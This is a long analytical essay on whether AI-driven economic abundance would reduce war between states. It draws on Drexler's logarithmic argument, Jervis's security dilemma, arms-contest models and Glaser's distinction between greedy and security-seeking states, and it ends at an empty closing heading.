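# Security dilemmas and preventive war in a world made rich by AI

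## The argument from abundance and the problem of security

AI-enabled abundance is the growth in total wealth, by many times within years or decades, that advanced AI would bring about. Some writers expect it to make war between states much less likely, since states with plenty would gain little by taking more. Scholars of international politics have long had reason to doubt this, because states also arm, and sometimes attack, out of fear, and a rich neighbour can be as frightening as a poor one. If AI makes every state rich, why would they still fear one another?

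The hope depends on AI far more capable than ordinary software. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed them at nearly all. Such systems could do research, including research on better AI, and William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), think this could fit a century of technological progress into a few years. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports this objection. It also reports the hope that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, citing Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his early work on nanotechnology.

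### Drexler's argument

Drexler made this argument in a 2018 talk in London and again in an August 2024 essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. "Paretotopian" combines "utopia" with "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

He starts with two actors dividing a fixed stock of one unit of resources, so whatever one gains the other loses. He then takes the logarithm of the quantity as a rough measure of what the resources are worth to their owners. On that scale every doubling counts the same, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. With a fixed stock, the loser of a lopsided division now suffers more than the winner gains, but their interests remain opposed.

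Drexler then compares a 50 per cent expansion of the stock with a thousandfold one. The table applies his assumptions to an actor who begins with half of one unit, and shows the change in natural logarithmic utility from that starting point.

| Total resources | Actor ends with half | Actor ends with 90% | Actor ends with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 0 | +0.59 | −1.61 |
| 1.5 | +0.41 | +0.99 | −1.20 |
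| 1,000 | +6.91 | +7.50 | +5.30 |

Raising its share from half to 90 per cent adds ln 1.8, or 0.59, to an actor's gain in every row. With 50 per cent growth, this more than doubles the gain and leaves the other side poorer than before. With thousandfold growth, the expansion alone yields a gain of ln 1,000, or 6.9, and the larger share adds less than a tenth to that. Even an actor left with a tenth of the total gains 5.3, so at this level of growth securing a share matters far more than enlarging it.

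The last step in the argument is that, in Drexler's phrase, "greed brings risk". An attempt to take nearly everything provokes resistance, and a war could destroy the gains that both sides were about to enjoy. Suppose an equal split is available, and a failed grab wipes out the expansion and leaves the actor with what it has today. In the thousandfold case, the grab is a good bet only if its chance of success is above 92 per cent. With 50 per cent growth, the threshold falls to 41 per cent.

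Growth has not already pacified the world because it has been too slow for anyone to plan around. Drexler puts the historical rate at about 3.5 per cent a year, at which a thousandfold increase takes two centuries. His argument depends on the increase happening within the period that today's leaders are planning for.

The argument also depends on people judging the gain from where they stand now, as Drexler concedes in a footnote. A strictly logarithmic measure values an increase in one's share from 50 to 90 per cent equally at any level of total wealth, so by that measure abundance alone never makes greed less rewarding. Drexler replies that people do not feel it that way. Someone living on $100,000 a year would be very eager to double it, but much less eager to turn a windfall of $100 million into $200 million. A bigger share is worth less to people who see it from today's position, as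 one part of a single enormous change. He adds that the same is not true of a series of small decisions.

Suppose the thousandfold expansion arrives as ten doublings and the two sides bargain over each one separately. Each doubling is worth 0.69, only slightly more than the 0.59 gained by taking the greedy share. On the same assumptions as before, trying to take that share is now worthwhile if it succeeds 54% of the time. The argument is therefore strongest when leaders foresee the whole expansion and agree in advance how to divide it, and considerably weaker if they deal with the growth one year at a time.

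Even if all this is right, Drexler has dealt only with actors who might fight to get more, as he acknowledges. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* he puts "fundamental security issues" outside the essay's scope and gives only his conclusion: "Defensive stability can be established despite asymmetric resource distribution." He adds that one actor's resources need not threaten another's safety. The essay doesn't argue for this conclusion, but in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024) and other essays Drexler supports it with the prospect of AI designing and building defences on a vast scale, under mutual inspection. A later synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, states the limit of the abundance argument more directly: "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security."

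### Anarchy and the security dilemma

The literature on security, which the argument from abundance leaves out, begins with anarchy. In international relations, anarchy means that no authority above states can protect them or enforce their agreements. The term does not imply disorder. A person threatened by a neighbour can call the police, but a threatened state can turn only to its own army and to allies who may not come.

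In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), John Herz described how groups that live side by side without a higher authority make each other less safe by trying to protect themselves. He called this the security dilemma. Each group worries that others will attack, dominate or annihilate it, so it acquires more power. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and their preparations confirm the original worry. No group ever feels entirely safe, so they all keep accumulating power, even if none of them wants to attack. The dilemma does not require scarcity, so it could arise among very rich groups as well as hungry ones.

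In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explained when the dilemma is severe and when it hardly matters. He began with a story from Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, so their interests don't conflict, but the hunt can still fail. A hunter who suspects that another will leave has reason to leave first, and voicing his suspicion gives the others the same reason. For states, the stag is mutual disarmament, and the hunter left at his post is the country that disarmed while its neighbours did not.

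Jervis thought states face a harder problem than the hunters. A government that is content today cannot bind its successors to stay content, and the means a state uses to protect itself can usually harm others too. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but a navy strong enough to guard a country's shipping is also strong enough to raid other countries' coasts.

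Jervis takes an example from a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. In it, W. G. Nicholson wrote that Britain would gain a considerable *defensive* advantage if it alone built a railway, while Russia would gain a considerable *offensive* advantage if it alone did. If both built, they would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build and, as Jervis points out, never mentioned the possibility that neither side would.

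Drexler's own numbers can show how much of this fear remains without greed. His *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) scores the choices of two great powers in an age of advanced AI. If both cooperate, each gets +95. If only one seeks domination, it gets +100 and the other gets −100. If both seek it, each faces an uncertain "±100?". The small gap between 95 and 100 reflects his argument that, given abundance, winning everything adds little to a generous share.

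Now take a state that does not care about winning at all and scores victory at the same 95 as cooperation. Count the contest between two would-be dominators as zero, halfway between its possible results, and let *q* be the chance that the rival seeks domination. Then:

- cooperating is worth 95(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, or 95 − 195*q*;
- arming for domination is worth 95(1 − *q*), or 95 − 95*q*.

Arming is the better choice for any *q* above zero, so even a state without greed does better to arm if it has a one per cent doubt about its rival. Cooperation can be the better choice only if even the victor loses something by racing. If the expense and danger of racing cut the value of victory to 60, for instance, the state does better to cooperate as long as *q* stays below about 26 per cent.

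These figures are only illustrative, and the result would not surprise Drexler. He writes that states would choose cooperation given "mutual confidence", and he blames their failure to cooperate largely on a belief that stable defence is impossible. But his argument then depends mostly on confidence, which is scarce under anarchy.

Jervis offers the optimist some support, because he argues that a state's fear of being cheated depends on how much it would lose. A hunter who will starve without a meal today is likely to chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions, while a well-fed one can wait. States that can survive a nasty surprise need not react to every ambiguous sign, and great wealth might give them that resilience, for example through spare industry and stockpiles. Jervis also suggests that people dread defeat less if they expect to profit economically from it. But the worst result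 of misplaced trust is the loss of sovereignty, and a country a thousand times richer has no less sovereignty to lose.

### Offence, defence and the four worlds

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending (the offence-defence balance) and how well an outsider can tell a defensive capability from an offensive one (distinguishability).

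In peacetime, the balance between offence and defence affects how much rival states spend on arms. Suppose that 50 cents of defence cancels each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. If one state adds $100 million of arms, its neighbour can restore its own safety with $50 million, the first state answers with $25 million, and the additions keep shrinking, for a total of $200 million. If cancelling a dollar takes $1.20, the additions instead grow from $100 million to $120 million to $144 million, and keep growing. In a crisis, the balance determines whether a frightened state does better to strike first or to dig in and absorb an attack.

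Distinguishability matters because it lets peaceful states recognise one another. If fortresses can be used to defend but not to invade, a state that builds only fortresses gives its neighbours evidence that it does not plan to attack. Jervis combines the two conditions to describe four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell offensive from defensive forces** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma persists but is milder, and states can often be safe together. Jervis thought most of history looked like this. |
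| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. An aggressor's choice of weapons gives warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces, and aggressors reveal themselves. |

In his nuclear example of the doubly stable world, both superpowers rely on missile submarines that nobody can find. The missiles can punish an attacker but are little use for destroying the other side's submarines, so one country can build more of them without making the other less safe. Better ways of finding submarines would make this world more dangerous, even if no government became more aggressive.

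Leaders' beliefs about the balance can matter as much as the truth. In 1914 trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, but most decision makers had learned from Bismarck's quick, easy victories that attacking worked. They armed and mobilised as if they lived in the most dangerous of the four worlds, when Jervis thought that a better understanding of their own weapons would have put them in the safest. Leaders could make the same kind of mistake about any new military technology, including AI. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that estimates of what it can do are often wrong, so beliefs about it could easily be mistaken. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler expects AI to move the world from Jervis's most dangerous category to his most stable one. This forecast requires both of Jervis's conditions to change, and rivals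 would have to come to share it.

The security dilemma explains only some rivalries. Jervis himself later argued that it had not caused the Cold War, as the historian Francis Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*. Some states are greedy and would expand even if they felt secure, so reassuring them achieves little. The dilemma explains how states that seek only security can still end up arming against each other or fighting, which is more troubling for the argument from abundance.

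### Three motives for war

Thomas Hobbes distinguished greed from fear in *Leviathan* (1651), where he named competition, diffidence (distrust) and glory as the three causes of quarrel in human nature. Competition makes men invade for gain, diffidence for safety, and glory for reputation. Drexler's arithmetic applies to gain. He is cautious about glory, and grants that great wealth may soften the concern with status but that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic".

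A state concerned for its safety may fear an imminent attack, or it may fear being too weak to resist one later. The first fear can lead to a *pre-emptive attack*, which a state makes because it believes its rival is about to strike. In the summer of 1914, both sides thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation, and each knew that the other thought so. The second fear can lead to a *preventive attack*, which a state makes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. The rival in this case may have no plans to attack anyone.

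Jack Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) traces the preventive motive to leaders who see their military power declining relative to a rising adversary's and fear the consequences. The motive is stronger when they expect a faster decline, expect to end up further behind, or think a later war more likely. Bismarck once called preventive war "committing suicide from fear of death", but Jervis notes that he also believed no government that thought war inevitable would be foolish enough to let the enemy choose the moment.

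In practice the motives mix. Jervis thought it partly misleading to ask whether Germany went to war in 1914 to expand or to protect its position, since its leaders saw war as the best way to do both. Distinguishing the motives is still useful because abundance affects them differently. It can weaken the motive of gain, for the reasons Drexler gives. Its effect on the fear of an imminent attack depends on which weapons states build with their new wealth and whether striking first with those weapons gives an advantage.

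Fear of future weakness is the most awkward of the three because it responds to differences in growth. If AI makes one of two equal states a thousand times richer and the other a hundred times richer, the slower state gains 4.6 by Drexler's measure, a huge improvement, but its share of their combined wealth falls from half to 9 per cent. Drexler's argument was meant to make such a lopsided division unattractive, yet here it comes about without either state seizing anything. If armed strength follows wealth, the slower state then faces a rival with ten times its means. Its leaders may see this coming while the two are still evenly matched, which is when a preventive attack has the best chance of success.

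The extreme case is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all others and keep that position. Some writers think the first state to reach superintelligence could gain one. Rendall and colleagues warn that the mere possibility could set off an intense security dilemma. But they doubt that China or the United States would readily attack a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, especially while officials tend to treat superintelligence as science fiction.

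Drexler sees the danger too. In a footnote to *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he remarks that if one power became confident of winning the race for such an advantage, an adversary might see an existential threat that called for "a preemptive strike". By Levy's distinction the strike would be preventive, since the leading power could provoke it just by winning the race, even if it was not about to attack.

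## Why greater wealth does not reduce the demand for arms

Rich states can still fear each other because armed strength is relative. Suppose one state has 200 tanks and its neighbour has 100. If growth lets both build ten times as many, the first state still has a two-to-one advantage. Both populations may live far better, but the weaker state is no safer. Economists have turned this intuition into a model that also predicts how much of its new wealth each state would spend on arms.

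### The contest function

The model uses a *contest function*, a formula that converts two sides' arms into their chances of winning. In the simplest version, a side's chance equals its arms divided by all arms. If the two sides hold G₁ and G₂ (G stands for guns), the first side's chance is

p₁ = G₁ / (G₁ + G₂)

The state with 200 tanks wins two times in three, and so does the state with 2,000. The two-thirds can also stand for the share of the disputed goods that a side would get in a settlement made under the threat of war.

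When growth enlarges both sides' forces in proportion, the odds of winning stay the same only if they depend on the ratio between the forces. Jack Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) compares this assumption with one in which the odds depend on the difference. Suppose that 12 units of arms against 10 give the stronger side a 55 per cent chance of winning under either assumption. If both forces grow tenfold, its chance stays at 55 per cent if the ratio matters but rises to 88 per cent if the difference does. Growth could therefore make a slightly weaker state much less safe if the difference matters. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) mainly use the ratio version in *Economics of Conflict*, but they knew of no empirical estimates of how arms translate into victories.

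### How much two equal states would arm

Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas developed the standard model. Two states each produce output worth Y. Each spends part of it on arms and turns the rest into consumer goods, and then the two contest the combined stock of goods. The first state can expect

V₁ = [G₁ / (G₁ + G₂)] × (2Y − G₁ − G₂)

Suppose Y is 100 for each state and both spend 10 on arms. Each can then expect half of the remaining 180, or 90. If one raises its spending to 35, it can expect 78 per cent of the remaining 155, or about 121, while its rival can expect only 34. The rival has the same incentive to spend more, so low spending on both sides does not last.

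Spending settles where one more unit of arms gains a state exactly as much as it costs. Multiplied out, the first state's payoff is 2Y·G₁/(G₁ + G₂) − G₁, which is greatest when

2Y·G₂ / (G₁ + G₂)² = 1

Because the states are identical, G₁ and G₂ are the same amount, G. The equation becomes Y/(2G) = 1, so G = Y/2. With output of 100, each state spends 50 on arms and consumes 50. With output of 1,000, each spends 500 on arms and consumes 500.

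Growth is still worth having in this world because consumption rises tenfold. But it doesn't reduce the fraction spent on arms, and the amount each side could save by mutual disarmament rises from 50 to 500.

A more general version of the contest function raises each side's arms to a power *m*, which measures how decisive arms are. When *m* is small, even a large advantage in arms does little to improve a state's odds of winning. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that each state spends a fraction *m*/(1 + *m*) of its output on arms, regardless of its wealth. That fraction is a half when *m* is 1, a third when it is 0.5 and about 9 per cent when it is 0.1.

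### What the model leaves out

No country at peace spends half its output on arms. The model's figure is this high mainly because it assumes that everything the two states make can be captured. A conqueror can seize an oilfield much more easily than the skills of a workforce. If only a fraction θ of the goods can be captured, the same calculation puts arms spending at θ/2 of output. With θ at 5 per cent, the military share would be 2.5 per cent, which happens to be the world average in 2025. But the share would still be the same at every level of wealth.

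The share of wealth spent on arms changes only if growth changes the share of wealth that an army can capture. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025), two groups contest part of the land that yields oil, and their arms spending is proportional to the amount of contested land and to the price of oil. Growth therefore raises the demand for arms only when it raises the value of things that an army can take. The optimist's best reply to the model is that AI might mostly create wealth that armies can't take.

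Another objection is that the states in the model are greedy, since each arms partly to take the other's goods. Suppose instead that neither wants the other's goods, but each fears losing its own and expects to keep a fraction equal to its share of all arms. Each then maximises [G₁/(G₁ + G₂)] × (Y − G₁), and in equilibrium each spends Y/3 on arms. Removing greed cuts arms spending from half of wealth to a third, but spending still grows in proportion to wealth.

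Peace need not reduce the demand for arms either. If fighting would destroy some of the goods in dispute, both sides do better to divide them without a war. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that when the two sides expect to divide the goods in proportion to their chances of winning, they arm exactly as much as if they expected to fight, because each side's share still depends on its arms.

### Armed peace

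The basic model has a single round, whereas real states face each other year after year. In *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, the political scientist Robert Powell (1993) studied two states that must repeatedly decide whether to attack and how to divide their resources between arms and the things they value for their own sake. He proved that under certain conditions neither ever attacks, although both must keep spending on arms to deter the other. The states care about their relative strength only because it affects whether they can go on enjoying what they have, and Powell concluded that the long debate over whether states pursue absolute or relative gains was superfluous.

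In Powell's model, arms do not accumulate from one period to the next. Fearon (2011) let them accumulate in *Arming and Arms Races* and found that two equal states may build up arms until neither could gain enough from a sudden burst of arming (a "break out") to make attacking worthwhile.

Fearon's mechanism links the arms a state needs to its rival's wealth. Suppose a state would attack if its chance of winning rose above 60 per cent. Under the simple contest function, each side is safe if its stock of arms is at least twice what its rival could add before it responded. If both states have an output of 100 and can turn a tenth of it into arms in that time, each needs a stock of 20. If output rises to 1,000, each needs 200. If automated factories also let them turn half of that output into arms in the same time, each needs 1,000. A rich neighbour with flexible factories is therefore dangerous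 even if it has few weapons, because it could build many quickly.

### What growth can buy

Growth also makes arming easier to afford. If an economy grows tenfold and its government spends the same share on the military, it can buy roughly ten times as much force without its citizens giving up anything they already have. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets, puts US military spending in 2025 at $954 billion, or 3.1 per cent of GDP. The same share of an economy ten times the size would be about $9.5 trillion, more than three times what the world spent that year.

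The size of a country's forces is limited by people as well as money. A quarter of US defence spending goes on military personnel, and the jobs are concentrated among people aged 18 to 24 (Ilzetzki and Reichardt 2026, *GI Jobs*). *The rise and fall of armies* (Adams 2025) traces military employment over a thousand years and attributes its recent decline to the replacement of soldiers with equipment. AI could take this much further by running arms factories and operating weapons with very few people. A government could then enlarge its forces without taking many workers from civilian jobs or asking many parents to send their children to fight. There is already a hint of this in Ukraine, where SIPRI describes Russia buying large numbers of cheap weapons and using drones to make up for some of its lost aircraft and armoured vehicles.

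Greater wealth does not automatically produce military power. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from a Washington think tank, includes faster growth and greater productive capacity among five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China. It adds that a state would still have to use AGI for valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which may sometimes be unworkable. Military spending can also fail to produce results. An essay from Economics from the Top Down (2026) points out that the Pentagon outspends Iran's military more than a hundredfold, yet the US military could not achieve any of President Trump's objectives against Iran. The essay's explanation is that a military can be expensive because it is powerful or because it and its contractors are well paid. The G in the contest function stands for usable force, which budgets measure only roughly.

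### Rich states with modest armies

The historical record supports the optimistic view better than the model does. Data from Our World in Data show that the share of national income that countries spend on their militaries has broadly declined since the Second World War. Adams's model implies that faster growth can reduce military spending, because states that expect to be much richer later have more to lose by wrecking a peaceful relationship now. Wealth can also pay for defences that threaten nobody. In the model in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024), peace requires little arming when defence has a strong advantage.

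But arsenals can grow even as the share falls. Our World in Data notes that total military spending, adjusted for inflation, has risen substantially in recent decades. SIPRI's figures show that the share and the total can move very differently.

| | Spending in 2025 ($ billion) | Real change, 2016–25 | Share of GDP, 2016 | Share of GDP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2,887 | +41% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
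| United States | 954 | +11% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| China (estimate) | 336 | +62% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Russia (estimate) | 190 | +96% | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| Germany | 114 | +118% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Ukraine (estimate) | 84 | +1,501% | 3.7% | 40% |
| Japan | 62 | +61% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

China comes closest to the model's prediction. The share of GDP it spends on its military has hardly changed in a decade, so its military spending has grown with its economy. SIPRI counts 31 consecutive annual increases. A neighbour who looked only at the share would miss the growth in China's ships and aircraft. China also has room to spend more. If it had spent the same share of GDP as the United States, its 2025 military budget would have been about $610 billion.

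Germany and Japan kept their military shares low for decades while they were rich, which shows that wealth alone doesn't compel a state to arm heavily. Both have since raised them. SIPRI links Japan's build-up to concerns about China and North Korea, and its account of the worldwide increases emphasises rearmament and heightened insecurity. European spending doubled in real terms between 2016 and 2025. Low military shares seem to have depended on a sense of safety, and wealth did not keep them low once that sense faded. The official totals may also be too low because, as Skaperdas and Vaidya observe, they can leave out intelligence, the long-term care of veterans and nominally civilian research that is military in practice.

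All these figures come from a period of ordinary growth. Changes in each country's military spending, and in that spending as a share of GDP, imply that between 2016 and 2025 the Chinese economy grew by around 60 per cent and the American by about a fifth. Those rates, roughly 5 and 2 per cent a year, leave little room for a leap in output per worker. At 2 per cent a year, an economy takes about 350 years to grow a thousandfold. AI-enabled abundance had not arrived by 2025, so we cannot tell for certain from these figures how states would behave if it did.

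### When one rival grows faster

Differences in wealth between two states affect their arms spending less than one might expect, up to a point. In the standard model with *m* equal to 1, states with outputs of 140 and 60 both spend 50 on arms. The poorer state spends a much larger share of its output because it has more to gain from the contest than from producing goods. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power.

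The paradox fails once the richer state has more than three times the output of the poorer one. In the earlier case, where two states start equal but one grows to ten times the output of the other, the slower state now spends all its output on arms. The faster one spends only 23 per cent of its output and still has a 70 per cent chance of winning. That leaves the slower state a 30 per cent chance, compared with one in eleven if both spent the same share.

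The slower state does fairly well on average in this contest because it has a chance of taking a much richer neighbour's goods, but it also has a 70 per cent chance of losing everything. The states in the model are indifferent to risk, unlike real governments, which also could not spend their whole output on arms for long.

The faster-growing state may have reason to worry too. If AI makes it four times as productive as its rival at making civilian goods but no better at making weapons, it gives up more civilian goods for each weapon it builds, and it ends up with half as many arms as its rival.

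Even ordinary differences in growth can shift the military balance. By SIPRI's figures, the United States spent about four times as much as China on its military in 2016. By 2025 the ratio had fallen to 2.8, partly because the United States had cut military aid to other countries. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth, and the power shifts it produces, as a cause of war.

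Fear of a rival's growth can also keep both sides poorer. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's model, two countries trade under the threat of a future conflict. The smaller country gains relatively more from the trade, and it arms more heavily than its size would suggest. If the larger country is large enough, it stops trading and gives up its own gains.

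## States that want more and states that want safety

In the contest model, greedy states and frightened states both arm heavily, but they would respond very differently to sudden riches. The argument from abundance therefore depends on telling them apart. The political scientist Charles Glaser has worked out the distinction most carefully.

### Glaser's definitions

Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, classifies states by their reasons for expanding. A *not greedy*, or security-seeking, state is satisfied with its borders and would expand only to protect its safety. A *greedy* state also wants to expand for reasons other than safety. Glaser admits that these terms are awkward but considers the usual ones misleading. "Status quo state" suggests a country that never starts a war, but a country content with its borders may well start one to protect them. "Expansionist"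 covers states that conquer for safety as well as those that conquer for gain.

The definitions imply that a greedy state would still want the territory if it were certain that nobody would ever attack it, while a security-seeking state would not. The territory's value to a state is *a* + *s*, where *a* is what it would be worth if the state had no enemies and *s* is the value of the safety it adds. For a security-seeking state, *a* is zero. For a greedy state, *a* is positive, but *s* may be positive too, so a state can be both greedy and insecure.

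Glaser thought this combination was missing from earlier work, which relied on two models that Jervis had described. In the *spiral model*, a state that isn't greedy arms itself out of fear, and threats make it more afraid. In the *deterrence model*, a greedy state that feels quite safe keeps trying to gain more until someone stops it.

| | Feels secure | Feels insecure |
|---|---|---|
| **Not greedy** | Leaves its neighbours alone. | Spiral model. May arm or attack out of fear, and reassurance can calm it. |
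| **Greedy** | Deterrence model. Expands unless others deter it. | Expands both for gain and out of fear. Threats restrain the greed but feed the fear. |

Greed and insecurity are both matters of degree, and they can have a common source. A greedy state may provoke its neighbours into an alliance, fail to see that it caused the alliance, and conclude that enemies surround it. Or its leaders may justify a land grab as self-defence and come to believe their own excuse.

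In *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), Glaser argues that a state's motives, military capabilities and information should determine its strategy. The most important information is what it knows about its adversary's motives. Abundance could change motives and would certainly pay for more capabilities, but a government would not directly learn from it what its rival wants. In *Realists as Idealists* (2011), Mearsheimer objects that the theory is normative, meaning that it prescribes what states should do and does not explain what they do. So even if rich and satisfied states should cooperate by Glaser's logic, it doesn't follow that they will.

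### A buffer zone, a lost territory and a ruler's survival

Suppose a state occupies some of its neighbour's land because it fears invasion. The neighbour loses the land whatever the motive, but under Glaser's test the occupier is security-seeking if it would not want the land in a safe world. Greater wealth could satisfy this motive only if the state could use it to buy the same safety in another way.

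A buffer is useful mostly because it gives the defender time to mobilise. If an invading army advances 50 kilometres a day, a strip 200 kilometres wide gives the defender four days. A richer defender might learn to mobilise in two days, and could then give half the strip back. But if its rival has also grown richer and can now advance 100 kilometres a day, the defender needs the whole strip again. If the defender still takes four days to mobilise, it needs 400 kilometres.

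Real cases are rarely this easy to classify. Analysts disagree about whether Russia invaded Ukraine because it felt threatened by NATO or because its leaders believed that Ukraine belonged to Russia. Glaser (2024) suggests in *Fear Factor* that both may be true, and argues that if so, no Western policy was likely to have kept the peace. If NATO had stopped expanding, Russia might have waited longer, but its greed would have remained. Admitting Ukraine would have made Russia less secure. Higher Russian incomes would probably not have removed either motive.

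China's claim to Taiwan is harder to classify. Chinese officials regard the island as part of their homeland, so they see unification, by force if necessary, as a matter of security. Glaser argues in Foreign Affairs that this is, strictly speaking, a dispute over the political status quo and not a security dilemma. He points out that even purely defensive weapons on Taiwan would alarm China, because they could make the island more willing to declare independence. If China would want Taiwan even if it had no enemies, its motive counts as greed under the 1992 definition, although people who think the island is already theirs would find the word insulting.

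AI could multiply China's output a thousandfold, but there would still be only one Taiwan. Suppose, using Drexler's logarithmic measure, that a state's utility is the natural logarithm of its wealth, and add a fixed 0.1 if it holds a certain territory. The state would give up about 9.5 per cent of its wealth to get the territory, however rich it was. That is $1.9 trillion for a state with $20 trillion, and $1.9 quadrillion for one a thousand times richer. Growth therefore makes the state willing to spend far more on something that growth cannot supply. Growth might also discourage the state from going to war by giving it more to lose, but the state would still want the territory.

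Drexler accepts part of this. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* he traces war to tribes competing for land, but adds that religion, ethnicity and grievance have since become fairly independent causes. He expects the effects of competition for resources to persist even if the competition disappears.

A leader who starts a war to stay in power may not share his country's motives. He fears losing office rather than foreign invasion, and he would fight even if his country were perfectly safe, so his state behaves like a greedy one. Abundance might help by letting him buy off his generals and the public. It could also pay for a comfortable retirement, though money cannot guarantee that his successors won't put him on trial. But control of the state is worth much more when the state is a thousand times richer, both to him and to anyone hoping to replace him.

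A dictator's fear may also come from abroad. Glaser mentions an interpretation of NATO's expansion in which the alliance wanted to spread democracy for reasons unrelated to its own security. Such a policy threatens a dictator's position even if it leaves his country's borders alone, and growth does not reduce that threat.

### What abundance can buy off

The usual case against the optimists is that abundance buys off greed but not fear. The hard cases show that "greed" here has to mean material greed. With that correction, the argument runs as follows:

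1. Some states would fight to get goods that their people or rulers want to consume.
2. Abundance would supply those goods more cheaply and safely than conquest.
3. So abundance would weaken this motive for war.
4. Other states would fight because they fear what a rival could do to them.
5. Abundance does not reduce what a rival could do, and may increase it.
6. So abundance would not weaken the fear.

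Drexler's reasoning about greed holds up well for ordinary goods. He adds that people can have enough of some things, and that any number of people can use the same information at once, so nobody has to take it from others.

The reasoning about fear is weaker. Britain has enough nuclear weapons to destroy dozens of American cities, but Americans don't worry about a British attack. Fear depends on both what a rival could do and how likely it seems to do it. Abundance might therefore reduce fear indirectly, by making rivals less greedy.

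Suppose a state thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is greedy, and that a greedy rival would have a 10 per cent chance of conquering it. Its overall risk of being conquered is then 2 per cent. If abundance cuts the chance that the rival is greedy to 5 per cent, but new weapons raise a greedy rival's chance of success to 50 per cent, the overall risk rises to 2.5 per cent. If the chance of success rises only to 20 per cent, the overall risk falls to 1 per cent. So states could become less afraid even as arsenals grow, if greed declines fast enough and other states notice.

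### Whether states without greed have anything to fear

Randall Schweller's *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996) gives the optimist some support. Schweller argued that there is no real security dilemma without greedy states. If every state wants only safety and they all know it, none has reason to fear the others. If some states are known aggressors, their neighbours are right to be afraid, and arming against them is self-defence rather than a tragic misunderstanding. On this view, if abundance removed greed, the fear should go too.

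Andrew Kydd's *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) went further and argued that security seekers can usually identify one another, so they seldom fight. A government reveals its aims through its ideology, its treatment of minorities and weaker neighbours, and the military forces it builds. A state that wants only safety can behave well in all these areas even when this requires sacrifices, and an aggressor will find this behaviour hard to imitate.

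The reply to Schweller is that uncertainty about what other governments want is enough to produce the dilemma, since even a small doubt can make arming the better choice. Schweller is right that governments must suspect greed before they fear each other, but the suspicion can be false.

Kydd's argument is harder to answer because he accepts the uncertainty and expects good conduct to clear it up, though sometimes it doesn't. Glaser recalls that when the Obama administration moved more forces to East Asia in response to China's growing military, China took the move as a sign of hostility because it thought the American forces already there were sufficient for their stated purposes. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* tested a model of Kydd's in laboratory experiments. Signals changed behaviour in the direction he predicted, but players cooperated significantly less often than the model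 implied. Reassurance also depended heavily on how much trust there was to begin with, and great-power rivals usually have little.

Rosato (2026) is even more pessimistic. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, he finds that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. Kydd could answer that in most periods the great powers have included at least one greedy state, so a record of competition does not show how security seekers treat each other.

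If aggressors have a strong reason to be patient, good conduct is also weaker evidence that a state wants only security. Suppose that a third of possible rivals are greedy, that security seekers always treat their weaker neighbours well, and that only a quarter of greedy states do so. A state that sees its rival treat weaker neighbours well can then lower its estimate of the chance that the rival is greedy from 33 to 11 per cent. But if greedy states expect AI to bring them dominance within a few years, nine in ten of them might behave well until then, and the same conduct would lower the estimate only to 31 per cent.

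In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) warn of this kind of patience and add a problem they call *type shift*. Standard models of signalling assume that a state's motives stay the same, but officials leave office, and those who remain may change their aims. A rival may expect American aims to become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. No official has ever held that much power, so officials' current behaviour is poor evidence of how they would use it. Even if a rival used Kydd's method to correctly identify a state as security-seeking, it could still fear what that state would want ten years later.

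How much this should worry a rival depends on whether dominance is possible. Patell and Guest note that rivals may doubt whether AI could deliver a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten their survival. A rival that gave each of these even odds, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of all three at one in eight.

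In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe the technology can do, whether or not they are right. Even if AI could never make a disarming first strike possible, a leader who feared that a rival was close to being able to launch one could order a preventive attack.

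### If greed faded and nobody could tell

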